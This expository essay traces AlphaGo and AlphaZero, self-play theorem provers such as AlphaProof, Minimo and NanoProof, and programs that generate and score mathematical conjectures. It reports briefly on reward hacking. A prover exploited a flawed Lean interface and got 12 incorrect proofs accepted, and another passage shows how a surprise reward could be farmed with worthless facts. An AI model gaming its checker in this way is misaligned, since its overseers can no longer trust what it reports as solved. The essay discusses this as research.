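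Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used almost identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. Training took 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess version overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours and finished training in nine. Training was this fast largely because 5,000 TPUs generated the games, and the same nine hours of work would take a single chip about five years.

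In the first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

The final version of the paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, answers most of this. It reports a new match of 1,000 games against Stockfish in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move. Matthew Lai, one of the team, wrote in a forum thread, *Alphazero news* (2018), that these were the time limits of the computer championship final that Stockfish had won. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, taking about 57% of the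 points. This was a clear win, but a narrower one than its unbeaten first match had suggested. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it was far more selective about which positions it examined.

AlphaZero also won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. *Learning to Play* treats AlphaZero's generality as the surprise. Programmers had built each earlier strong program around the peculiarities of one game, and AlphaZero was the first to be both general and strong.

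### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. This move, called a shoulder hit, is a common way to press on a stone from above, but players usually make it one line lower. Pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent build territory along the fourth, and strong players had long thought this gave away too much.

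Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commentating in English, called AlphaGo's move very strange, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui said it was "not a human move", and then called it beautiful. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied. He lost the game, and later said the move had persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative.

David Silver, who led the research, later reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits. The network that guided the search had learned from human games, so its probabilities were estimates of what people would play. A low probability didn't show whether a move was good, and a terrible blunder could also have scored 1 in 10,000.

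Under the selection rule, the search can still find a move with such a low prior. Suppose that every move so far has a value of about 0, and that the favourite has a prior of 0.4. The rare move then gets its first visit after the favourite has had about 4,000, which is the ratio of their priors (0.4 divided by 0.0001). If that visit turns out well, the rare move's average value rises and the search keeps returning to it. This example illustrates the formula above and does not reconstruct what AlphaGo computed that day, but the principle is the same. The move had a low prior because it looked unlikely based on human games, but AlphaGo rated it highly after looking ahead.

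*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) calls move 37 a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. That seems a little strong, because people also sometimes find moves that almost nobody would play. In game four Lee played move 78, a wedge in the middle of the board, and DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, as it had for move 37. AlphaGo then played badly and lost. Go players hadn't expected that a program could find such a move, or that they would come to admire it.

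### What experts had forecast for Go

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. The usual source for this is Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years.

Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose article appeared the day before the match with Lee, found other forecasts that did better. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength and put superhuman Go four years away, which was about a year too early. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. At a meeting of game AI specialists around the same time, attendees generally agreed that a serious effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

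Nobody had surveyed the experts properly, so it is impossible to know how many shared Coulom's view. Those who remembered making a good forecast also had good reason to mention it afterwards. Yamashita's result was partly luck, since progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage concedes that repeating the exercise in 2015 would probably have given a later date. The older data are also poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning from David Fotland, another Go programmer, that early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no reliable ratings.

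Professional players were surprised for a different reason. Lee said before the match that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He had AlphaGo's games against Fan to judge by, and in those it did play at a weaker level than his. But they were five months old, and AlphaGo had improved a great deal since.

### Whether AlphaGo beat the trend

Brundage argues that much of AlphaGo's jump in strength came from its hardware. The largest version that DeepMind tested used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program. The smallest used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best commercial programs. Both versions used the same algorithm, but the smallest was rated around 2,200 and the largest well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. AlphaGo also had 15 to 20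 people working on it, while rival programs usually had one or two.

Other programs were improving quickly too. Early in 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank on KGS, reportedly with the help of neural networks, and two researchers at Facebook had raised their program by two or three ranks within months. The programs compared with AlphaGo in its paper were therefore already slightly out of date, and its lead over its rivals was smaller than that comparison suggested.

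The pattern also holds outside Go. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined five areas, including Go and weather forecasting. It found that designers had increased the computing power they used faster than hardware was improving, and that this had made their systems more capable.

Hardware can't explain all of this progress, though. AlphaGo's policy network beat Pachi without looking ahead, while the best earlier network of that kind had won only 11% of its games against Pachi. Match-day hardware explains even less of the success of AlphaGo Zero, which beat its predecessor 100–0 with a twelfth as many chips. Its team also compared network designs on the same training data and found that using a deeper type of network and combining policy and value in one network each added about 600 Elo points.

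But comparing only the chips used in the match leaves out the enormous computing power needed to train AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero.

Whether AlphaGo beat the trend therefore depends on whether progress is measured over time or per unit of computing. AlphaGo arrived years earlier than Coulom expected and close to when Yamashita expected. Brundage thinks there was probably some gain per unit of computing, but that nobody could say how much because nobody had run the rival programs on comparable machines. I think his is the safest reading of the 2016 evidence. To get the date right, a forecaster would have had to predict both how much money and effort a large company would put in and how fast the algorithms would improve.

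### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues at Oxford and Google DeepMind asked whether AlphaZero's network contained chess ideas that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

They looked for a concept as a direction among the network's internal numbers. For a given position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, and some lines that it rejected. At each step of each line they recorded the numbers in one layer of the network, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a rejected one. They then searched for the simplest vector v, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, that satisfied

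v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a vector picks out something that stays higher in the preferred line, and may be part of the reason AlphaZero prefers it. To avoid elementary ideas, the team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

Most of the candidates were useless, so the team used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The team took an earlier version of the network that seldom chose AlphaZero's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did, and removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

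Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried chess puzzles built from the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four chose its move more often on new puzzles than they had before. In one position, most players would capture a kingside pawn with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

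Four players is a very small sample, and comparing each player's results before and after can't separate learning the concept from getting used to the puzzles. The experiments with networks are better controlled, because the team also trained some student networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those improved much less. A grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, but a match doesn't prove that the grandmaster understood why the move was good. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they followed the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They had to work out the concepts from examples, because the method produces a vector for each concept, not a description in words.

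## Self-play applied to proving theorems

AlphaZero needed a game with positions, moves, an indisputable result, and an opponent of its own strength. Formal mathematics has close equivalents for the first three but no opponent. The systems that apply self-play to theorem proving differ mainly in what they use in place of the opponent.

### Proving a theorem as a game for one player

The equivalent of a board position is the *proof state*, which lists the statements the prover still has to prove, called *goals*, and the assumptions it may use for each. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that proves a goal or replaces it with other goals. Once no goals are left, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof, and the outcome of that check serves as the result of the game.

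*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) illustrates this with the fact that, for whole numbers from 0 up, n × m = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0. One tactic splits the problem into four goals, according to whether each number is zero or larger. The prover needs only one tactic that works, but it must prove every goal that tactic leaves. A search tree with both kinds of branching is called an AND-OR tree.

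The prover NanoProof is a small open system that follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaProof. It receives a reward of −d for a proof whose tree is d steps deep, so its value function estimates how many steps remain, whereas AlphaZero's estimated the result of the game. If a tactic leaves goals that need 2, 3 and 7 more steps, the position is 7 steps from the end. The hardest goal determines the position's value, just as the opponent's strongest reply determines the value of a move in Go.

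Moves fit the analogy less well. A Go program can list every legal move, but a tactic is a line of text, so nobody can list all the possibilities. The network proposes a few (six, in NanoProof), Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the search can sample more later. Goals can also depend on each other. To prove that 2 ≤ 5 by way of some number m, a prover has to show that 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5. Choosing m = 9 settles the first goal and makes the second impossible to prove, so the search can't treat the two separately.

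The biggest difference between Go and theorem proving is that random moves still produce a winner in Go, but random tactics almost never complete a proof. A failed search also reveals little, because the statement may be false or the proof may be one step further on. Researchers at Caltech faced this difficulty when they turned the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a 1965 question in group theory, into a game in which a single player tries to reach a "home" position. According to Scientific American's *How an Unsolved Math Problem Could Train AI to Predict Crises*, some positions need billions of moves, while the team's program has managed thousands. The team found that starting with easier positions helped, because a program given only hard ones doesn't learn how to handle them.

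The checker also has to be reliable, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts and can train a prover to exploit its errors. Kripner and Straka at first used an interface to Lean that did not send the result of each tactic to the kernel, and it accepted 12 incorrect proofs of competition problems from their prover. They fixed the interface and now check every finished proof separately in Lean.

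A program that plays Go against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. A fixed list of theorems doesn't adjust to the prover's ability. Suppose a prover makes 16 attempts at each theorem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the prover finds at least one proof 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, it finds about one or two proofs in total across a thousand such theorems. The prover also learns little from theorems it can always prove. Dong and Ma (2025) observe in *STP* that training on a fixed list therefore soon plateaus, because correct proofs of the remaining theorems are too scarce to learn from.

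### AlphaProof

DeepMind's solution was to use an enormous number of problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says that AlphaProof combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that before any reinforcement learning, the network learned to imitate human provers from pairs of proof states and next tactics in libraries such as Mathlib. In this respect, AlphaProof is more like the original AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, than AlphaGo Zero.

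People have written far too few formal proofs to train such a system, but they have written many problems in ordinary language. DeepMind fine-tuned its language model Gemini to translate about a million of these into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem if both figures describe the same training set. A mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise, though it may be less interesting, because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement and Lean checks the result.

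AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, and training on the proofs and disproofs it finds prepares it for harder problems. NanoProof chooses what to attempt using a simple rule based on AlphaProof's. After a few attempts at each theorem, it gives less weight to theorems it has proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved. It therefore practises mostly on theorems at the edge of its ability, much as a Go program does when it plays itself.

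People set the original problems behind AlphaProof's training data, and a machine translated them into Lean. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) describes AlphaProof as training on "millions of self-formulated problems", which is easy to misread as meaning that it invented them.

AlphaProof generated some of its own problems during its best-known test, the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2024. When it couldn't solve a contest problem, it generated variations, trained on the proofs of those it could solve, and continued until it found a full solution. A hypothetical variation on a claim about all whole numbers might cover only the even ones. This part of AlphaProof comes closest to self-play, although it generated the variations only to solve a problem that somebody else had chosen.

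People translated the Olympiad's six problems, worth seven points each, into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The AI systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others.

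Kripner and Straka added up AlphaProof's reported computing in TPU-days, the work that one of Google's chips does in a day. Translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning. Training on variations of a problem took another 500 TPU-days per problem. At that rate, a three-day effort on one problem would occupy about 170 chips.

Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge its limits on other kinds of difficult problems and leave these to future research. Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher, told Science Media Centre Spain in November 2025 that AlphaProof had succeeded in school and undergraduate mathematics, where the concepts are known and relatively fixed, but that research also requires new concepts and theories. He saw no sign that AI would manage this in the short or even the medium term. The research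 results of 2026 make his forecast look much too cautious, but his point about concepts is still a fair criticism of AlphaProof, which can only prove or disprove statements that have already been written down.

### Minimo: starting from the axioms

The closest mathematical counterpart of AlphaGo Zero is a small system called Minimo. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave it only the axioms of a subject, the basic assumptions from which everything else follows. Its network started with random weights, and it had no human proofs to imitate and no list of theorems. The same network proposes conjectures and tries to prove them.

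A random network that writes freely would produce gibberish, so Minimo lets it choose only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Where a number has to come next, for instance, the network can write zero or the successor of some number, but not the name of a type. Finished statements are always grammatical, though they may be false or pointless. The program discards any statement still unfinished after 150 symbols, which happens less than 10% of the time.

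The conjecturer is meant to produce statements that are provable but hard. Poesia and colleagues measure a proved statement's difficulty by how low a probability the current network assigned to its proof. Suppose a proof has three steps, to which the network assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The whole proof then had a probability of 0.01, or a surprisal of 6.6 bits. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the surprisal falls to about one bit and the statement counts as easy. The conjecturer then has to produce something harder, just as AlphaGo Zero had to beat a better version of itself.

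Most searches fail, especially early on, but Minimo can also learn from the failures. Suppose it tries to prove that (a + 0) + 0 = 0 + a but only reaches (a + 0) + 0 = a. The program can relabel this search as a successful proof of the second statement. Poesia and colleagues obtained hundreds of new true statements, with proofs, from failed searches in this way.

Minimo improved at proving theorems in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. A system that sets its own tests could seem to improve just by choosing convenient ones, so Minimo was also tested on theorems that were not part of its training, taken from a classic logic textbook and from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial on basic arithmetic. It improved on these too. This is good evidence that a self-play loop can start from axioms alone, but the mathematics was elementary.

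Poesia and colleagues also point out that mathematics has no rule for which statements are worth proving, whereas the rules of Go define what it means to win. No training method removes this difference. Minimo uses difficulty, which a program can measure, in place of worth.

### STP and the problem of ugly theorems

Unlike AlphaZero, which learned without human games, Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) starts with two language models already trained on human text, a conjecturer and a prover. The conjecturer receives a known theorem and proposes a somewhat harder one. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), which describes a different approach to theorem proving, the conjecturer is meant to propose theorems just beyond the prover's current ability, while the prover works on both the original theorems and the new ones. Both models then train on the results, so the problems get harder as the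 prover improves.

Dong and Ma took the idea from mathematicians, who make progress partly by inventing new conjectures and exercises, often variants of known results. This is a sensible way to train a prover, but a variant of a known theorem is very different from a linking conjecture.

Rewarding difficulty also rewards complexity that requires no new idea. For example, a calculation with 40 multiplications is harder to get right than one with four. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that both systems ran into this problem. Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated rather than deeper, and Dong and Ma had to add filters to remove inelegant statements. Go doesn't have this problem, because a player can't win just by making the position more complicated.

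Another experiment had language models propose conjectures and prove them in Lean. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) reports that this loop rediscovered a research-level theorem, well beyond Minimo's arithmetic. It also identifies producing deeper and more insightful conjectures as the main task for future work.

### A theory of when self-play keeps growing

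Chen and Li (2026) analyse conjecturer-and-prover systems mathematically. They treat theorems as the points of an infinite graph, with an edge between two theorems of similar meaning if every prover of a given kind succeeds on both at nearly the same rate. A prover that has mastered one theorem therefore has a good chance of proving its neighbours. Their basic conjecturer takes a random walk from the theorems in the current training set to neighbouring theorems, which become the next training set.

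Whether this leads anywhere depends on how well connected the graph is. For the simplest random walk, their condition is that there must be a constant κ such that every finite set of theorems A satisfies

κ · |∂A| ≥ deg(A)

Here |∂A| is the number of edges that lead out of A, and deg(A) is the sum of the number of edges each theorem in A has. A fixed share of the set's connections must lead outside it, however large the set becomes.

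Two graphs show the difference. In an endless square grid, each point has four neighbours. A block of n × n points has a degree sum of 4n² and 4n edges leading out, so κ would have to be at least n. No constant is large enough for every n, so the grid fails the condition. In an endless tree, no path leads back to its start. If every point has three neighbours, a connected set of n points has a degree sum of 3n and n + 2 edges leading out, so κ = 3 is always enough.

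Chen and Li prove that, if the condition holds and training works as they assume, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If it grew by 10% a round, for example, it would be 117 times as large after 50 rounds. The proof applies to an idealised system, in which a program can efficiently list a theorem's neighbours and a prover trained on a sample of theorems will do well on others from the same source. It doesn't address the empirical question of whether real mathematics is more like the tree or the grid.

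Exponential growth could also consist entirely of longer and longer sums. To rule this out, Chen and Li count the theorems within τ steps of something the prover can prove, where τ is a small number chosen in advance. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems, with the first prover's all in one cluster and the second's spread over two. The second prover has more theorems within τ steps, and Chen and Li call its knowledge more diverse.

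They also give a measure that a conjecturer can try to increase. Start at a theorem from the training set, take τ random steps, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. The diversity of the training set is

Div = 1 / Σ q(x)² / π(x)

where the division by π(x) takes place inside the sum, and π(x) is a weight that, for the simplest walk, is the number of neighbours x has. If all the weights were 1 and every walk ended at the same theorem, the diversity would be 1. If the walks were equally likely to end at any of 20 theorems, each q would be 1/20, the sum would be 20 × 1/400 = 1/20, and the diversity would be 20. The improved conjecturer favours neighbours from which random walks lead to different places, and Chen and Li show how a neural network could learn to estimate this.

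The theory has an implication for linking conjectures, though Chen and Li don't draw it. If two fields have had little contact, their theorems probably form clusters with few edges between them. A plain random walk would then rarely cross from one cluster to the other, and would mostly produce more theorems about the field where it started. Crossing would help the improved conjecturer produce a more diverse set of theorems. But the diversity score only measures how widely spread the theorems are, and a widely spread set can still be uninteresting.

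### How far self-play explains the systems of 2026

By 2026 the strongest Lean provers had well surpassed AlphaProof's Olympiad score. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) compares several on the 2025 Putnam, a 12-problem contest for undergraduates. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 problems, and AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad. AxiomProver has also solved and formalised open research problems, including Fel's conjecture in algebra.

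These scores don't show how much self-play contributed, because a contest measures the finished system and not where its training problems came from. Like AlphaZero, Aristotle uses tree search, which it combines with informal reasoning. Seed-Prover 1.5 is a language model trained to use tools as it works. But a system can use tree search without setting its own training problems, and vice versa.

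A fixed rule can also serve as the conjecturer, in place of a neural network. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates problems by taking a theorem and dropping one of its assumptions. For example, the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd becomes the claim that every prime is odd, and the model has to find the counterexample, 2. The model also earns partial credit for proving that 2 violates the dropped assumption, as any counterexample must, so it can still learn from an attempt that falls short. The rule produced about 575,000 candidate problems. After training on these and other data, the model's first-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher than the strongest rival's. A fixed rule can supply many practice problems, but it doesn't get better at choosing them as the model improves.

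Kripner and Straka leave open whether small models with a tree search can compete with large language models given the same computing power. On MiniF2F, a standard set of formalised competition and undergraduate problems, NanoProof solved 50.8% of the test problems, while an earlier version of Seed-Prover solved 99.6%. But NanoProof used about 63,000 times less computing power than AlphaProof, so its lower score is weak evidence against the method.

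The famous results of 2026 came from general language models, which are very different from AlphaZero's single-game networks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the OpenAI system that settled the unit distance problem as a general-purpose reasoning model, and Claude, which Alpöge used for the Riemann hypothesis, is also a general model. Their generality doesn't show how they learned mathematics, because a general model can train on problems set by people, problems generated by another model, or both. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how Claude learned mathematics either, because it is evidence only about the theorem.

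It is therefore too early to say whether self-play contributed to these results. It would help to compare two copies of the same model trained with the same computing power, one on set problems alone and the other with a conjecturer as well.

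## How machines generate conjectures and judge which are interesting

Programs have been proposing conjectures for about fifty years. A program that combines symbols by fixed rules can write statements faster than anyone can read them. The hard part is finding a rule that keeps only the few that deserve a mathematician's time.

### Three early programs and their filters

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM as a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s. It started with elementary ideas about sets and developed them using hand-written rules of thumb. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of rules at 243. One rule was to look at the extreme cases of any interesting function. Applying this rule to the function that lists a number's divisors led AM to the numbers with very few divisors, which include the primes.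 AM then rediscovered Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

AM chose its next task from a list, where each task had a numerical priority based on the reasons for doing it, and always took the one with the highest priority. Lenat had written the rules that supplied those reasons, so the program's standard for what was interesting was largely his, and it worked less well as AM moved away from the ideas he'd had in mind.

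Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, generated conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. It computed a list of quantities for each graph in its store and proposed inequalities between those quantities. One of its conjectures was that in a connected graph, the average distance between points is never larger than the independence number, which is the size of the largest set of points with no line between any two of them. For five points joined in a row, the average distance is 2 and the independence number is 3. Fan Chung proved the conjecture in 1988.

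Fajtlowicz's best-known filter, the Dalmatian heuristic, keeps an inequality only if it holds for every stored graph and, for at least one of them, gives a sharper bound than every inequality already kept. After keeping the conjecture above, Graffiti would reject the true but weaker claim that the independence number is at least the average distance minus 1.

The Ramanujan Machine, which researchers at the Technion in Israel introduced in 2021, looks for formulas for constants such as e and π. One of its finds was

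e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

The program computes many fractions of this kind and many simple expressions in the constant, looks for pairs whose first digits agree, and recomputes those pairs to many more digits. If it compared 10^12 pairs, about 100 would agree to ten digits by chance, but almost certainly none would agree to fifty. This is a very good test of whether a formula is true, but it doesn't test whether the formula is interesting. Most of the interest came from the researchers' choice of famous constants.

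Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine could only relate quantities that people had put on their lists. Such a program could have found McKay's link between the Monster and the j-function only if somebody had listed numbers from both.

### PatternMiner

In the 2021 knot project, people chose the data, interpreted the neural network and wrote the conjecture. In *PatternMiner*, Zeng, Hasan and colleagues (2026) give most of this work to an agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results. They tested it on five problems from a well-known survey by the combinatorialist Richard Stanley.

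One of the problems concerns Kronecker coefficients. A partition of n is a way of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers, such as 10 = 9 + 1. Any three partitions of n have a Kronecker coefficient, a whole number that comes from the symmetries of n objects and is never negative. Stanley's problem asks what these numbers count. PatternMiner's work on it shows the steps of the method:

1. The user supplies a broad objective, a budget and some literature.
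2. The agent chooses a task that a small model can learn. Here the task was to predict, from the three partitions, whether the coefficient is zero.
3. The agent computes examples with mathematical software, trains the small model on some of them and tests it on others.
4. It examines which inputs the model relies on. In this case they were the largest parts of the three partitions.
5. It turns the pattern into a precise statement and compares this with the literature. Here it had rediscovered a known condition. Subtract the largest part of each partition from n, and if one of the three results is greater than the sum of the other two, the coefficient is zero. For partitions of 10 with largest parts 9, 9 and 5, the results are 1, 1 and 5, so the coefficient is zero.
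6. It searches for counterexamples and uses them to revise the statement or train another model. When the agent tried to extend the condition to the first two parts of each partition, a counterexample refuted the extension.

The agent can attempt a proof at any point, and every proof goes through an adversarial review.

Over 205 sessions, PatternMiner obtained new results on four of the five problems, but not on Kronecker coefficients. Zeng and colleagues' summary lists seven conjectures PatternMiner generated. It proved two and refuted two, two remained proposals, and one was a pattern in the data. The researchers judged novelty themselves, by searching the literature for earlier versions.

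The researchers also had to intervene on one problem, where the agent kept finding examples that needed five, then six, then seven dimensions without checking whether the sequence continued. They told it to look for a construction that worked in every case, and the result became one of the main theorems.

There is some evidence that interpreting the small model helps. Two agents received the same predictions from a trained model, and one also received measurements of the model's inner workings. That agent wrote a rule that was right for 214 of 249 new pairs of examples, while the other agent's rule was right for 174.

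All of the results belong to algebraic combinatorics, so none links two fields. In one of them, PatternMiner narrowed down how the combinatorial invariance conjecture could fail in the first unsettled case. OpenAI has since superseded that result by resolving the whole conjecture, which was also the subject of DeepMind's second project in 2021.

### MECA and a search for the next Riemann hypothesis

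In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build a conjecture together with part of an argument for it. Some agents propose partial arguments, called mechanisms, and others check them. Each mechanism comes with a record of what it requires, what it proves and what is still missing.

Their example compares two versions of a step in an optimisation method. If the curvature of the first version is at least 2, and the curvatures of the two differ by at most 0.1, the results of the two steps differ by at most 5% of the length of the second step. This holds only while both results stay inside a certain region. Nobody has yet shown that they do, and this gap becomes part of the open problem. MECA accepts a conjecture if its mechanisms cover a substantial part of the route to a proof or disproof and leave one to three gaps.

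Long and colleagues gave 100 of these conjectures to an automated prover, with five hours for each. It proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. Ten of the 54 had defects such as a missing assumption, so 44 were well-posed open problems. That is a respectable yield, but the test measures how clear and difficult a conjecture is, not how interesting it is.

In another test, MECA received older papers and tried to reconstruct the main results of 20 papers published after 2023. It scored 69 out of 100 for closeness to the real results, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted and revised. Neither system could look up the newer papers, but the underlying language model could still have been trained on some of them.

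The evaluation did not cover whether any of the 100 conjectures linked two fields, and MECA's design makes such a link unlikely. MECA fixes the central object, the permitted assumptions and the source material before the search starts, and later revisions can't change them. This keeps the agents from drifting to an easier problem, but it would also have kept them from getting from the Monster group to the j-function unless the sources already covered both.

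Wong, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, look for conjectures that could organise a field as the Riemann hypothesis does. They had GPT Pro, an OpenAI model, generate 20 candidates and score each out of ten for how fundamental, new and potentially significant it was. The last stage translated the candidates into Lean and tried to prove them with two automatic tactics. All 20 were valid Lean statements, and neither tactic proved any of them. Wong and colleagues treat this as a sign that the candidates are neither known nor trivial.

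Passing the Lean checks is very weak evidence that a candidate is a deep conjecture. Two of the 20 that passed every check are titled "Multi Direction Candidate Screening Draft" and "Three Direction Conjecture List", so they don't appear to be conjectures. The printed Lean statements also consist mostly of labels. In the one for the candidate with the highest total score, any object with a certain class, proxy and four invariants has a certain relation, and all of these are identified only by code names. Unless those names have real definitions, a tactic would fail to prove the statement however shallow the idea was.

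Several candidates propose links between distant fields, and most of these scored badly. One, a supposed correspondence between quantum entanglement and the distribution of prime numbers, got 2.5 for novelty. The experiment did not test whether any candidate was true.

### Turning interest into a number

A program that searches on its own needs a way to score interest at every step. HR, a program from 2000 that invented mathematical concepts, scored them with simple formulas. Applicability was the share of known examples that fit a concept. Eight of the numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, so the concept of a prime scores 0.4, while one is an even prime, so that concept scores 0.05. Comprehensibility was 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build the concept.

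Tsoukalas and colleagues learn the formula instead. Their *interestingness function* is a short program that takes a concept and the theory built so far and returns a number. A language model writes many of these functions, and an evolutionary search keeps the best and prompts the model for variations on them. The researchers test a function by having it guide a theory-building program in repeated 60-second runs. The program earns a point whenever it rediscovers one of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook.

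In runs that started from basic arithmetic, random choices averaged 4.4 points, HR's comprehensibility score averaged 8.6, and the best learned functions averaged 24.0, though their scores varied a lot between runs. Programs using these functions found powers and prime numbers, but few of the textbook's conjectures. Some functions also rated equality too highly and filled the theory with redundant statements.

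These functions learn what textbook authors have already found interesting. That may carry over to new mathematics, but the test can't show whether it does, because concepts that aren't in the textbook earn no points.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, avoid the need for a list of right answers by rewarding *Bayesian surprise*, the change in a model's beliefs after it sees the evidence. Their system receives a set of scientific data and no research question. It proposes a hypothesis and asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true. Then it writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data, shows the model the result, and asks again. The answers give two probability distributions for θ, the chance that the data support the hypothesis. If p₀ is the distribution before the evidence and p₁ the one after, the Bayesian surprise is

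BS = ∫ p₁(θ) log₂ [p₁(θ) / p₀(θ)] dθ

Suppose the model answers "true" three times out of ten before the test and ten times out of ten afterwards. Its average belief rises from 0.33 to 0.64 (the second figure counts all 20 answers), and the Bayesian surprise is 3.6 bits. The system counts a result as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5. A tree search much like AlphaGo's then selects which line of hypotheses to extend. The reward is 1 for each surprising result and 0 for any other, regardless of the number of bits.

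On 21 data sets from fields such as biology and economics, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than its competitors when each was limited to 500 hypotheses. Specialists were surprised by 67% of the findings classified as surprising for the model. These results are encouraging for data analysis, but none of the tests involved mathematics.

The original system doesn't update the model's beliefs as it searches, so it can count a close variant of an earlier finding as a surprise again. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) measures surprise against beliefs that change with experience. Across five domains, its new search accumulated 31% more surprise by this stricter standard than the original did.

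A more serious problem for mathematics is that a true statement can seem improbable and still be worthless. For example, the last six digits of 3^100 are 522001. To someone who thought all million possible endings equally likely, this would carry 19.9 bits of information, far more than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis carried for Claude. A language model that hadn't done the calculation should give the statement a probability near zero, then raise it to nearly one after seeing the working, which would earn the full reward. A program could keep earning such rewards forever by changing the exponent.

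McKay's match between two six-digit numbers was no more improbable than that, but it led to the moonshine conjecture, while nothing follows from 522001. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that improbable hypotheses often have more scientific impact. But that evidence comes from research that scientists had already thought worth doing, which excludes most pointless truths. In *AutoDiscovery*, the choice of data sets also excludes some of them.

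### Cheap proofs and scarce conjectures

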